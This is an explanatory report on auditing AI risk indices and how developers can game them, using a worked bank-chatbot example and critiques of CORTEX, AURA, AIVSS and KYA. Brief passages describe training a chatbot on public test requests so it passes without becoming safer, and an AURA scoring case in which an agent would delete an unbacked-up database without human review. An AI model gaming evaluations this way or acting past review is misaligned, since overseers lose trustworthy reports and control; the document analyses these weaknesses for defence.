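# Can multi-dimensional risk indices for AI systems be audited and protected from gaming?

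## What a risk index is and what would make it auditable and hard to game

A risk index is a rule that turns several measurements of risk into one score or grade. Credit scores work this way, as do rankings of countries by their exposure to disasters. An AI risk index scores an AI system, or the company that develops it, on several kinds of risk, called dimensions, such as help with hacking or leaks of personal data. It then combines these scores into an overall result that a buyer or regulator can read quickly.

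A company under assessment wants a good total score, which it can get by making its system safer. It can also game the index, or circumvent it, by improving the score without reducing the risk.

People used indices long before applying them to AI. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), cites a count of more than 160, of which the most familiar rank countries. Three IBM researchers, Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, set out an early version of the idea for AI in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (2022). They proposed examining a finished model as a home inspector examines a finished house, without knowing how the builder worked. They named five dimensions that already had computable metrics: performance, fairness, privacy, robustness against attack, and explainability. They expected people to want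 an overall score but warned that it can hide critical information. They also asked that metrics be monotonic, meaning that an improvement in the model shows up in the score. A monotonic metric can still allow gaming, in which the score improves but the model does not.

### Building an index for one chatbot

In a hypothetical case, a software company wants to sell a bank a chatbot to answer customers' questions, and the bank asks an index builder to grade the chatbot. The builder keeps a file because the OECD handbook recommends written documentation at the end of every phase of the work.

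The builder first picks three dimensions: cyber misuse (the chatbot helps someone break into computers), manipulation (it talks users into false beliefs) and privacy (it reveals personal data). The builder defines each one in the file and notes what was left out, such as unfair treatment of loan applicants. The OECD advises starting from what is desirable to measure, not from whatever data exist. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* allows up to two thirds of the total time for settling the concept and the indicators.

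An indicator is a single measured item that feeds a dimension. For cyber misuse, the builder uses the share of 200 requests for hacking help that the chatbot refuses. For manipulation, the indicator is the number of points, on a 100-point scale, by which the chatbot shifts volunteers' belief in a false claim. For privacy, testers plant 200 fake customer records and count how many they can get the chatbot to reveal. This example uses one indicator per dimension to keep the arithmetic short, but the pocket guide calls for at least three and preferably five to seven. The file holds the exact tests and an argument that each one measures the risk it stands for, which statisticians call construct validity. The refusal test's validity is open to doubt, since an attacker who rephrases a request may get help that none of the 200 requests produced.

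Then someone runs the tests and collects the evidence. The file records who ran the tests, the date, the version of the chatbot, the settings and the raw logs. It also needs a rule for missing results. Statisticians often fill a gap with an estimate, but most of their methods assume that whether a value is missing doesn't depend on what the value is. The OECD handbook gives the example of rich households, which are less likely to report their income, and adds that no statistical test can detect such a pattern. The same problem arises when a developer withholds an embarrassing result.

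The results come in three different units, so the builder normalises them, which means putting them on a common scale. A usual method takes the worst and best results in a comparison group as 0 and 100 and places the chatbot between them:

score = 100 × (result − worst) ÷ (best − worst)

The file must record where the two ends of the scale came from, because an extreme case can become an unintended benchmark. If a rival that leaked all 200 records joined the group below, this chatbot's privacy score would rise from 20 to 80 without any change to the chatbot.

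| Dimension | Result | Worst and best in the group | Score | Weight | Points in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | refuses 90% of requests | 50% and 100% | 80 | 0.5 | 40 |
| Manipulation | shifts belief by 6 points | 12 and 2 | 60 | 0.3 | 18 |
| Privacy | reveals 40 records | 50 and 0 | 20 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Total | | | | 1.0 | 62 |

The weights set how much each dimension counts. The file lists them and the reason for choosing them, which might be an expert panel's vote. The OECD handbook says "weights are essentially value judgements" however they are set, and equal weights are a judgement too. With equal weights, this chatbot would score 53.

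The aggregation rule is the formula that combines the parts. Here it is a weighted average, but a builder could also use a geometric mean or the lowest score. An average lets the good result on hacking make up for the bad one on privacy.

The last step is to turn the total into a grade and base a decision on it. Suppose an A requires 85, a B 70 and a C 50, and the bank buys nothing below a B. The chatbot gets a C, so the bank rejects it. The bank could also set a gate, a minimum score on one dimension that a system must meet regardless of its total. The file records the grade boundaries, any gates, and who chose them.

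### What the score describes and what depends on it

An index can describe a model, a deployed system or a company. The model is the trained network. The deployed system is what customers use, which includes the model, its standing instructions (the system prompt), its filters, and the tools and data it can reach. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) scores models using public benchmarks, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies on their published safety policies.

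A score for one of these does not carry over to another. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* gives the example of an auditor who treats a model with a certain system prompt as representative of the deployed system. If the prompt later changes, the risk may change too. The difference is larger in the bank's case, because the bare model has had no access to customer records and cannot leak them, whereas the system can once the bank connects it to the customer database. Similarly, a company with a good privacy policy can still release a chatbot that leaks data.

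Indices also differ in how they are used. A public ranking informs readers and embarrasses developers that score poorly. In procurement, a buyer like the bank makes a grade a condition of the contract. A score can also act as a legal trigger, with duties that apply once it crosses a threshold. Piorkowski and colleagues point to two American rules that show the range. New York City requires an independent bias assessment of automated hiring tools and makes the result public, but sets no passing mark. Federal law caps the electricity that a refrigerator of a given size may use in a year, so compliance depends on a measurement. For AI, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly describes risk assessments as a way to tell whether a risk has crossed a threshold that requires specific action.

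The more that depends on the score, the more a company can afford to spend on gaming it. The chatbot needs eight more points for its B. It would get them by leaking 20 records instead of 40, or by refusing 196 of the 200 hacking requests instead of 180. If the requests are public, the company can train the chatbot to refuse those sixteen and change nothing else. Suppose this trick costs $100,000 and the real repair costs $1 million. If the grade only feeds a ranking and a B is worth $50,000 in good publicity, the company does neither. If a B wins a contract worth $500,000, only the trick is worth its cost. If a B avoids legal duties that would cost $10 million, both are worth their cost, but the trick is still $900,000 cheaper.

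Researchers in strategic classification, the study of how people respond to the rules that grade them, use the same comparison. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), the assessed party weighs its chance of passing by each route against the effort that route takes. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) adopts what it calls the common assumption that gaming takes less effort than improving. This is a modelling assumption, not a measurement, but it is sensible to plan for it.

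If the company loses the whole $10 million reward when an auditor catches the trick, a 9% chance of getting caught is enough to cancel the $900,000 advantage of gaming over repair. High stakes therefore favour gaming only when detection is unlikely.

### Auditable: recompute, trace, verify

Bogen (2025) observes in *Assessing AI* that people often use the terms auditing, evaluation, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and assurance interchangeably. A working definition of "auditable" can have three parts: an outsider can recompute the score, trace it to the evidence, and verify that the evidence is true.

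For the chatbot, recomputing means calculating the 62 from the results, scale ends, weights and formula in the file. Tracing means following the cyber score of 80 back to the 90% refusal rate, and then to a log of 200 answers with a version number and a date.

Suppose the company ran the hacking test itself, on a version with an extra safety filter, but sells the bank a version without the filter because it annoys customers. The version on sale refuses only 120 of the 200 requests, so its cyber score should be 20 and its total 32, well below a C. The arithmetic in the file still gives 62, and every number can still be traced to a genuine log, so an outsider who has only the file will find nothing wrong. To find the problem, someone has to put the requests to the chatbot the bank will use, or see company records that show whether the log came from that version.

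Much work on auditability concerns the first two abilities. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, lists documentation for external audits, traceability and reproducibility among the aspects of auditability. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) goes further, using fixed, versioned rules to turn evidence about a project's security controls into ratings and keeping a trace from each piece of evidence to each output. The same inputs always give the same ratings. This is useful, but an auditor who confirms that the calculation is correct still can't tell from it whether the inputs are true.

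Statisticians have audited indices outside AI for years, and those audits also mostly examine how the index is constructed. Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index*, tested whether that index's 78 indicators are consistent with one another and how the modelling assumptions affect the results. They found that a new indicator for youthful populations correlated negatively (−0.76) with the index it was supposed to contribute to. Their data checks looked at timeliness, outliers and likely reporting errors. A false figure of plausible size would probably pass these checks, and they call statistical soundness necessary but not sufficient. The JRC audit of INFORM Risk, an index of humanitarian-crisis risk in 191 countries, similarly covered data quality, statistical structure and modelling assumptions.

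### Non-circumventable, in two senses

"Non-circumventable" has no settled meaning either, so it needs two working definitions. In the strict sense, it means that the index cannot be gamed. In the practical sense, it means that reducing the risk is the cheapest way to improve the score, and that an auditor would probably catch a company that tried to improve it any other way.

An index can easily meet the strict sense of "hard to game" and still be useless. If an index graded chatbots by the year their developer was founded, a company could do almost nothing to change its grade. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) makes the general point that if behaviour cannot affect a rule's result, the rule cannot be gamed or reward good behaviour. An index that responds to real improvement has to rely on something measurable, and a company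 may find a way to change the measurement without improving.

Kleinberg and Raghavan instead offer a test of when a scoring rule can encourage the right kind of effort. In their example, a student has limited time and a teacher sees only a test mark and a homework mark. Studying raises both marks, while cheating raises only the test mark and copying answers raises only the homework mark. They prove that the teacher can find a rule that makes studying the student's best choice if and only if the student cannot get better marks by spending study time on cheating and copying instead. They also prove that if any rule that never lowers a grade because a mark went up can do this, a weighted sum of the marks can too.

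Suppose an hour of study adds 6 points to each mark, while an hour of cheating adds 10 points to the test mark alone and an hour of copying adds 10 to the other mark alone. Matching an hour of study would take 36 minutes of cheating and 36 minutes of copying, or 72 minutes in total. If the teacher counts both marks equally, the student gains more from an hour of study (12 points) than from an hour of cheating or copying (10 points). If the teacher counts only the test, the student gains more from cheating (10 points) than from study (6 points). But if study added only 4 points to each mark, 48 minutes of dishonesty would match an hour of study, and no choice of weights would make study the better use of the student's time.

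For a risk index, this suggests looking for indicators that all improve when a company fixes a real problem, while each trick improves only one. The builder has to know how much effort the fixes and the tricks take. A teacher has some idea how long cheating takes, but an index builder would mostly be guessing how hard it is for a company to train a chatbot to a test, compared with making it safer. The model also leaves out detection, so the practical definition includes it separately.

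Hiding the scoring rule makes an index harder for companies to game, but Kleinberg and Raghavan do not consider secrecy a robust solution, because people learn about the rule by watching the decisions it produces, and insiders learn sooner than outsiders. Secrecy would also make the index impossible to audit, since nobody can recompute a score from hidden weights.

### Where gaming can get in

The first chance to game the index comes in setting the scope of the assessment. Without falsifying anything, the company can submit the chatbot without its connection to the customer database. No records then leak, the privacy score rises from 20 to 100, and the total becomes 78, a comfortable B. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that this planning stage determines which impacts get emphasis and how people measure success. They also find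 a lack of stable scientific consensus about managing the risks of the most capable general-purpose systems, which makes a convenient scope easier to defend as reasonable.

A company can also game an index if it has a say in which indicators are used. Piorkowski and colleagues counted more than 70 metrics for fairness alone. A developer who may choose among them can try them all and report the one with the most favorable result.

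Gaming the evidence can involve a misleading log or an accurate one, and each needs a different remedy. An auditor who tests the real product would find that the log from the filtered version misrepresents it. Training on the sixteen public requests produces an accurate log of the real product, so checking the log would not reveal the gaming, but testing with new requests probably would.

The remaining weakness is in the aggregation, where one more point on cyber misuse adds two and a half times as much to the total as one more point on privacy. The company may therefore put all its effort into cyber misuse. If it honestly reaches 100 there, the total is 72, and the bank gets a grade B chatbot that still reveals 40 customer records. It is debatable whether this counts as gaming, because the chatbot really does help with hacking less often. But an audit that only verified the evidence would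 pass the score, because the evidence is true and the fault is in the formula.

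## What the arithmetic of scoring lets a developer exploit

The bank's chatbot could get its B through compensation, in which a good score on one dimension offsets a bad score on another. The aggregation rule determines how much a developer can exploit this. In the four rules below, x₁ to xₙ are the scores on n dimensions, a higher score means a safer system, and the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1.

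Weighted arithmetic mean = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Weighted geometric mean = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ

Lowest score = the smallest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ

Mean with gates = the arithmetic mean if every score reaches its own minimum, and a fail otherwise

Suppose system A scores 90, 80 and 20 on three dimensions and system B scores 60 on all three. The weights are equal, and the gate on each dimension is 40.

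| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 63.3 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 52.4 | 60 |
| Lowest score | 20 | 60 |
| Mean with gates at 40 | fail | 60 |

A ranks first only under the arithmetic mean. Under the geometric mean, it would score below B even with perfect scores on its two good dimensions, since 100, 100 and 20 give 58.5. The OECD handbook compares a more extreme pair, (21, 1, 1, 1) and (6, 6, 6, 6). Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. The handbook treats the geometric mean as a halfway solution because high scores can still make up for low ones, though less than they do under the arithmetic mean.

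With a geometric mean, a single zero also makes the whole total zero. If the builder sets the worst result in the comparison group to 0, as in the bank's example, any system that comes last on even one dimension scores zero overall. The builder can avoid this by starting the scale at 1 or 10, but the choice greatly affects the total. A system with scores of 90, 80 and the minimum would get 19 if the scale starts at 1 and 42 if it starts at 10.

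### A weight is a rate of exchange

In a linear index, the weights set how many points on one dimension make up for a point lost on another. Munda and Nardo (2005) prove in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* that such weights can't express importance, so a weight of 0.5 on cyber misuse can't mean that cyber misuse is the most important dimension. If a system loses one point on dimension j, it must gain some number of points S on dimension r to keep the same total. The loss is wⱼ and the gain is wᵣ × S, so S = wⱼ ÷ wᵣ. The chatbot must therefore gain 2.5 points on privacy for each point it loses on cyber misuse, whether its privacy score is 90 or 5.

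The rate also depends on the scale. In the bank's example, the privacy scale ran from 50 leaked records to none, so each leaked record lowered the privacy score by two points and the total by 0.4. Refusing two more of the 200 hacking requests added a full point to the total, enough to offset 2.5 leaked records. If the rival that leaked all 200 records joined the group, the privacy scale would start at 200, and the same two refusals would offset ten leaked records, even though the weights would still be 0.5 and 0.2. Auditors therefore have to look at the weights together with the ends of the scale, because they can learn little about what the index rewards from a published list of weights alone.

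A linear index also assumes that the rate at which one dimension offsets another does not depend on the remaining dimensions. According to the OECD handbook, this is doubtful for the environment, where several acidifying pollutants together harm plants more than the sum of their separate effects. Risks could also compound in a chatbot that leaks personal details and is good at manipulation, because it could use the details to manipulate people. An average of the separate scores would not reflect this added risk.

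Munda and Nardo advise index builders who want weights to express importance to stop adding scores. They recommend rules that compare systems in pairs and rank first a system that beats each rival on a weighted majority of dimensions. They admit that such rules can lose information about the size of the differences, which is a serious loss for a risk index. If system A beats system B on two of three equally weighted dimensions, A wins even if its third score is zero. A developer could aim for narrow wins on dimensions that hold just over half the weight and neglect the rest.

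### Where the developer spends its money

Because the weights act as exchange rates, a developer that cares only about the total can calculate where to spend its money. If one more point on dimension i costs cᵢ and adds wᵢ to the total, each unit of money spent there adds wᵢ ÷ cᵢ. The developer gains most by spending everything on the dimension with the highest ratio until its score reaches 100, then moving to the dimension with the next highest ratio.

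The bank's chatbot, with scores of 80, 60 and 20, needs eight more points for a B. Suppose raising a score by one point costs 5 units of money for cyber misuse, 1 for manipulation and 2 for privacy.

| Dimension | Weight | Cost per point | Gain per unit of money | Cost of eight more points in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | 0.5 | 5 | 0.1 | 80 |
| Manipulation | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 27 |
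| Privacy | 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 80 |

The company puts all its effort into manipulation, raising that score from 60 to about 87 and getting its B. It spends nothing on cyber misuse, which has half the weight, because improving that score costs five times as much. It would spend the money there only if cyber misuse had more than five times the weight of manipulation.

The same calculation applies whether a developer gains points by reducing risk or by gaming the test. The cost that matters is the cost of the cheapest way to gain a point. If training on the published hacking requests lowers that cost for cyber misuse from 5 to 0.5, the ratio for cyber misuse rises to 1 and the developer spends its money on that training. An auditor with rough estimates of these costs could use the same calculation to decide which indicator to check first.

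The constant cost per point is a simplification. If each further point costs more than the last, the developer spreads its money across dimensions until the ratio of weight to the cost of the next point is the same in each. Spending is then less lopsided, but the expensive dimensions still get less attention than their weights suggest.

The developer's best response depends on the aggregation rule. Under a geometric mean, one more point on dimension i raises the total by a proportion of roughly wᵢ ÷ xᵢ, so the developer compares wᵢ ÷ (cᵢ × xᵢ) across dimensions. A low current score now makes a dimension more attractive. For the chatbot, the ratios are 0.00125 for cyber misuse and 0.005 for both manipulation and privacy, so the company would split its next unit of money 3 to 2 between those two. Under the lowest-score rule, it would put everything into privacy until that score reached 60,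 regardless of the weights.

The OECD handbook concludes that countries with some low scores prefer a linear index. A developer that scores badly on one dimension has the same reason to argue for an average if the index builder consults it about the formula.

### When part of the risk has no indicator

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. The chatbot shows one way this can happen. Before anyone awarded contracts on the score, a good result on manipulation might have given the bank some evidence of how careful the company was in general. Once the company spends its whole budget on that dimension, the same result is mostly evidence that the dimension was cheap to improve.

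The problem is harder when an index has no indicator for part of the risk. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the standard treatment. In its model, an employer wants several things from a worker, who decides how to divide effort among them and is paid a fixed sum plus a bonus for measured results. The running example is a teacher who can spend time on basic skills, which a standardised test measures, or on curiosity and creative thinking, which it does not.

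The worker adds effort to a task until the bonus for doing more no longer makes up for the extra strain. If an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on the other, the worker will do both only if both pay the same bonus. When nobody can measure the second task, its bonus is zero, so an employer who wants both done has to pay no bonus for the first either.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a version of this for a builder renovating a house, who can put effort into finishing on time (measurable) or into attention to detail (not measurable). If the job is worth nothing without attention to detail, the best linear contract is a fixed wage with no bonus for finishing on time. They suggest this is why such bonuses are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality, but surprisingly rare in home renovation.

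The model implies that an AI index should attach lower stakes to the risks testers can measure when the remaining risks are harder to measure. Testers can easily count how often a system refuses hacking requests, but the chance that it escapes its developer's control is probably harder to measure. A large reward for refusals could therefore draw staff away from work on keeping the system under control.

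How far to follow this advice depends on whether people do some useful work without a bonus, as the proof assumes. If a developer's engineers would work on unscored risks anyway, a high-stakes index could do harm. If commercial pressure stops anyone from working on those risks either way, dropping the reward would lose the measured improvements and gain nothing. The model also allows for tasks that help each other, which makes rewarding the measured one more useful. Better access controls, for example, might reduce both data leaks and model theft.

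Holmstrom and Milgrom point to another option, restricting the competing activity instead of rewarding the desired one. Employers do this when they can't measure performance well, for instance by limiting outside work on company time. The bank could likewise forbid the company to connect the chatbot to certain records, and would then depend less on the privacy score.

### Why multiplying ranks goes wrong

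The calculations so far rely on measurements, which don't exist for many AI risks. For those risks, assessors instead use a risk matrix, a table in which they rate likelihood and impact on short scales, often from 1 to 5. They then read the risk score from the table or multiply the two ratings to get it. Here a higher score means more risk.

Suppose one risk scores 2 for likelihood and 4 for impact, and another scores 3 for both. Multiplying the scores gives 8 and 9, so the second risk ranks higher. But impact levels often stand for something like powers of ten, with level 3 meaning $1,000 of damage and level 4 meaning $10,000. With those values, the products are 2 × 10,000 = 20,000 and 3 × 1,000 = 3,000, so the first risk ranks higher. If the likelihood levels also stand for powers of ten, both products are a million.

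The ratings are ordinal, meaning they give only an order. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that nobody would multiply the words "high" and "moderate", yet multiplying them seems plausible once they have numbers attached. He retells an example about fuel leaks under an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the top rating for frequency, but the larger spill gets a higher rating for severity, so the ten-pound leak scores high and the one-ounce leak medium. Over a week, the one-ounce leak loses 52.5 pounds of fuel, more than five times as much as the other.

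That example comes from the risk analyst Tony Cox, the best-known critic of these tables. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) finds that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Very different risks can land in the same cell, and two users can give the same risk opposite ratings. Where frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe, Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" because they can lead to worse decisions than picking at random. Many AI risks plausibly follow this pattern. A chatbot often gives wrong answers, mostly with little harm, and may only very rarely help someone carry out a serious attack.

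Ranks also offer a developer some cheap moves. Krisper describes a method from engineering, failure mode and effects analysis, that multiplies ratings from 1 to 10, including one for how easily people can detect a fault. Improving the detection rating from 6 to 2 cuts the product by two thirds, even if the fault is just as likely and just as harmful as before. (Better detection does reduce harm when someone acts on the warning in time, but the formula gives credit either way.)

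The safety standard for cars is easier to exploit because assessors can rate exposure to a hazard either by how often a situation occurs or by how much of the driving time it takes up. Krisper warns that switching from one to the other can change the score entirely, so a manufacturer can argue for the measure that suits it without falsifying anything. In a borderline case, lowering the exposure rating by one step can move a component from the strictest safety class to the next, which he says halves the development effort.

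Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, defends matrices because they keep a workshop on track and focus decision-makers on the highest-priority risks. He says the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. In a reply to critics, he objects that they study matrices in isolation from the inputs people use in practice, but he agrees with most of their findings within that scope.

Cox asks for caution and careful explanations of the judgements inside the table, not for its abolition. Krisper goes further and wants fully quantitative methods, with ranges and probability distributions in place of ranks. That would fix the arithmetic, but someone would still have to supply the probabilities, and for AI these are often little better than guesses.

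A matrix seems acceptable for quickly sorting a few dozen concerns, but it is a poor component for an index with financial consequences. Talbot concedes that matrices can mislead when the people using them have an agenda, as a company rating its own product does.

### What gates and lowest scores fix, and what they cost

The obvious remedy for compensation is to forbid it, but a weighted average can't prevent compensation, as Lonkar (2026) proves in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*. The paper is theoretical and concerns software that reads invoices and bank statements, but the proof applies to any weighted average. A system that gets zero on the critical dimension and full marks on everything else has a total of 1 minus the weight of that dimension. If privacy has a weight of 0.2, a system that fails completely on privacy but gets full marks elsewhere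 scores 80 out of 100, and beats a system that scores 75 on every dimension. Lonkar's solution is to decide first whether a system passes every gate, and to use the average only to rank those that do.

A gate would direct most of the company's spending to the worst problem with the bank's chatbot, which is privacy. Suppose the bank requires at least 50 on privacy as well as a total of 70. The company then has to spend 60 units on privacy, which raises the total to 68, and about 7 more on manipulation to reach 70. The B now costs about 67 units instead of 27. The company will probably stop at 50 on privacy, though, because a higher privacy score wouldn't help it pass the gate.

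Regulators sometimes prefer one combined limit to a gate on each risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how the American rules for rocket launches once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. To simplify licensing, regulators replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. A launch with a risk of 80 in a million from debris and 5 in a million from each of the others would have failed under the old rules but passes now. The low risks compensate for the high one, which is easy to defend because all three numbers measure expected casualties. An index that adds leaked records to shifted beliefs has no such common unit.

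Gates and lowest-score rules are also more sensitive to measurement error than averages are. Suppose a system's true score is 60 on each of three dimensions, and each test has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The average of the three measured scores will be around 60, with a standard deviation of 2.9. The lowest will average around 56, with a standard deviation of 3.7. With ten dimensions, the lowest score averages about 52, so adding dimensions to an index for thoroughness lowers the grade of a uniformly decent system even if the new tests find nothing wrong with it.

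With a gate, the same noise can change whether a system passes. If the gate is 60, a system whose true score is 65 fails 16% of the time, and a system with a true score of 65 on each of three gated dimensions fails at least one of them 40% of the time. A system with a true score of 55 passes 16% of the time, but this rises to 58% if the developer may take the test five times and submit the best result. A developer can therefore game a gate by retesting, without changing the product, and an auditor can detect this only with a record of every attempt.

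Lonkar recommends that a gate use the upper end of a confidence interval for the error rate, so that a lucky result on a small test is not enough to pass. This protects the buyer but requires a lot of data. If a test finds no errors in n independent cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence. A chatbot that refused all 200 hacking requests could still have a failure rate of 1.5%. To show a rate below 0.1%, it would need about 2,995 cases without an error.

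Even that bound holds only if the cases are independent. Lonkar warns that invoices from one supplier's template are not, and hacking requests that reword each other surely aren't either. The bound also doesn't cover an attacker who keeps rephrasing a request until one version works.

The other drawback is that disputes concentrate on one indicator. In the weighted average, one more point on privacy added 0.2 to the chatbot's total. Under the lowest-score rule it adds a full point, so the reward for faking a privacy point is five times larger. Near a gate, a single point can decide whether the company gets the contract. The company then has a strong incentive to dispute how testers count a leaked record, or whether the customer database belongs in the test. A flawed privacy indicator, which does limited damage in an average, decides the result here. A gate therefore makes sense for dimensions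 where the indicator is hard to fake and there is plenty of evidence behind it, but those may not be the dimensions where the harm would be worst.

### Thresholds reward low estimates

Some safety proposals set limits on estimated risk instead of index scores. A risk threshold is the highest estimated likelihood of a given harm that a regulator or company will accept. In American aviation, for example, the likelihood of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Koessler and colleagues consider such thresholds for the most capable AI systems. A company would compare its own risk estimate with the limit before releasing a model.

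They acknowledge that a risk limit may reward artificially low estimates. A company that wants to release a model knows exactly which number it needs. Because there is little data on AI accidents, the estimate relies largely on models and expert opinion, which leaves the company room to get the answer it wants "with an added veneer of plausibility". Fixing the limit in advance makes this worse in one respect, because the company can no longer argue afterwards that a higher risk is acceptable and so has to get the estimate below the limit.

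They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to use more assessors, including outsiders. Companies could also split a risk into steps and give each to a different assessor, so that no single assessor controls the final number. For a biological attack, one person would estimate the increase in risk at the idea stage, and others would estimate it for the acquisition, magnification, formulation and release of the agent.

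Splitting has its own weakness if the final figure is the product of the five estimates. If each assessor lowers their estimate by a fifth, perhaps without noticing, the product falls by two thirds. The method probably works only if some of the assessors have no stake in the release.

Koessler and colleagues still favour risk thresholds, for five reasons. A risk threshold refers to harm to society, whereas a limit on a model's capabilities may target something harmless. It can use the same unit for different dangers, which helps a company spend its safety budget where it does the most good. It makes it more likely that someone acts on a risk estimate. It prevents a company from deciding what counts as acceptable after seeing the result. It also leaves the choice of safety measures open, so it doesn't lock in today's methods.

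As a compromise, Koessler and colleagues propose that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them, at least until the estimates improve. Crossing one might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests. Risk thresholds would mainly help set capability thresholds, which are limits on what a model can do. Evaluators can check these more reliably. This approach weakens the incentive to understate risk but does not remove it, since a low estimate still helps justify a higher capability limit. Koessler and colleagues accept that regulators may have to produce their own risk estimates to verify compliance, which would take considerable effort and expertise.

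## How proposed scoring systems choose and defend their weights

An index builder has to set specific weights and defend them to developers who receive bad grades. Several published scoring systems for AI give a formula and default weights, so anyone can check the arithmetic, but they offer much less evidence that the weights are right.

### Weighted sums in CORTEX and AURA

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, score 29 groups of AI vulnerabilities, such as leaks of personal data and prompt injection (malicious instructions that take over a system). They drew the groups from more than 1,200 events in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. Each group gets a likelihood L, which depends on the number of reports, and an impact I, both on scales up to 5. These produce a severity U between 0 and 1, which goes into a weighted sum:

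U = 1 − e^(−3 × L × I ÷ 25)

CORTEX score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

Here a higher score means more risk. C is the sensitivity of the setting, G the level of governance and regulation, T technical exposure, E public exposure, and R the risk that remains after safeguards. Scores of at least 0.70 count as High, and scores of at least 0.85 count as Critical.

The incidents determine the likelihoods but not the weights. Muhammad and colleagues explain that a weight of 0.35 keeps severity the dominant factor. That is a reason to give severity the largest weight, but 0.30 or 0.50 would also keep it dominant. In their main example, a general-purpose chat assistant, the other five components have the same values for every group and together add 0.4375. Two groups with a likelihood of zero therefore still score 0.438, and no group can score above 0.79, which is too low for a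 Critical rating however severe the vulnerability.

Recomputing the published figures turns up other problems. The incident counts for the 29 groups add up to 624, about half the number the team reports sorting. In a passage on missing audit trails, the team reports that lowering R from 0.60 to 0.55 raised the score by 0.02 to 0.03, but under the formula the score should fall by 0.0075. The treatment of governance is more worrying. The suggested G is 0.75 to 0.90 for a company with documented AI management processes and 0.85 to 1.00 for one with externally audited processes. Since the formula adds G to the risk, getting an audit makes the score worse. The higher values may reflect the fact that strict oversight usually goes with high-stakes systems, but a company that took the table literally could cancel its audit to improve its score.

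Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, score the individual actions of AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks on their own. Their formula is also a weighted average:

γ = 100 × (u₁s₁ + u₂s₂ + … + uₙsₙ) ÷ (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

Each s is the risk on one dimension, from 0 to 1, and each u is that dimension's weight. Each s is a weighted average over the contexts in which the action takes place. In the paper's example, core dimensions such as fairness and privacy get 50% of the weight, dimensions specific to the field get 40%, and dimensions specific to the action get 10%. The paper doesn't derive these percentages. The core dimensions come from comparing 11 governance frameworks and counting how often each dimension came up. These counts show that many people care about fairness, but not how much weight it should get.

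This split can let a dangerous action proceed without human review. Under AURA's sample thresholds, the agent may proceed automatically if the total score is below 30 and must ask a human if it is 60 or higher. Suppose an action scores 20 out of 100 on the core and field dimensions but 100 on the dimension specific to it, perhaps because it would delete a database with no backup. The total is 28, so the agent goes ahead. AURA also measures how concentrated the risk is, and that measure would be 48 out of 100 here, which could prompt a review, but the sample thresholds use only the total.

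Operators can also edit the weights while the system is running. In the paper's one worked case, an agent proposing to submit a sign-up form scores 58, two points below the threshold for involving a human. Consent is the highest-scoring dimension, at 80, and giving it extra weight equal to a tenth of the existing total would raise the overall score to 60. An operator tired of interruptions can just as easily change the weights to lower the score.

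### Points and multipliers in AIVSS and KYA

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, has its own scoring system for AI, called AIVSS. Quadri (2026), in *KYA*, describes it as a linear sum of risk factors followed by a single threat multiplier:

score = (sum of factors) × threat multiplier

A single multiplier scales every factor by the same amount, so it can't express that two features are worse together than apart. KYA, an open-source tool for governing AI agents, keeps the sum but adds a multiplier for each of several dangerous combinations:

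score = min(100, points × min(2, m₁ × m₂ × …))

An agent starts with 5 points. It gets 4 more for each tool that can change data, up to 60 more for the sensitivity of the data it handles, and 30 more if no human oversees it. If the agent runs code and accepts user input, the scoring system multiplies the total by 1.5. Every multiplier is at least 1, so no combination can lower a score.

Some of KYA's aggregation choices are sensible. For data sensitivity, it counts only the most sensitive type, because an agent with access to medical records is already high-stakes whatever else it can read. It adds up the points for powers such as running code and using a command line. An input source of unknown type gets more points than a declared external one, which discourages leaving the field blank.

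Quadri took the default weights from governance literature, his own attack tests and expert judgement, and does not claim they are optimal. He leaves calibration against field data to future work. To test the multipliers, he scored six agents with and without them, and the multipliers moved two agents into a higher risk band. This shows that the multipliers affect the result, but not that those two agents are more dangerous than the others.

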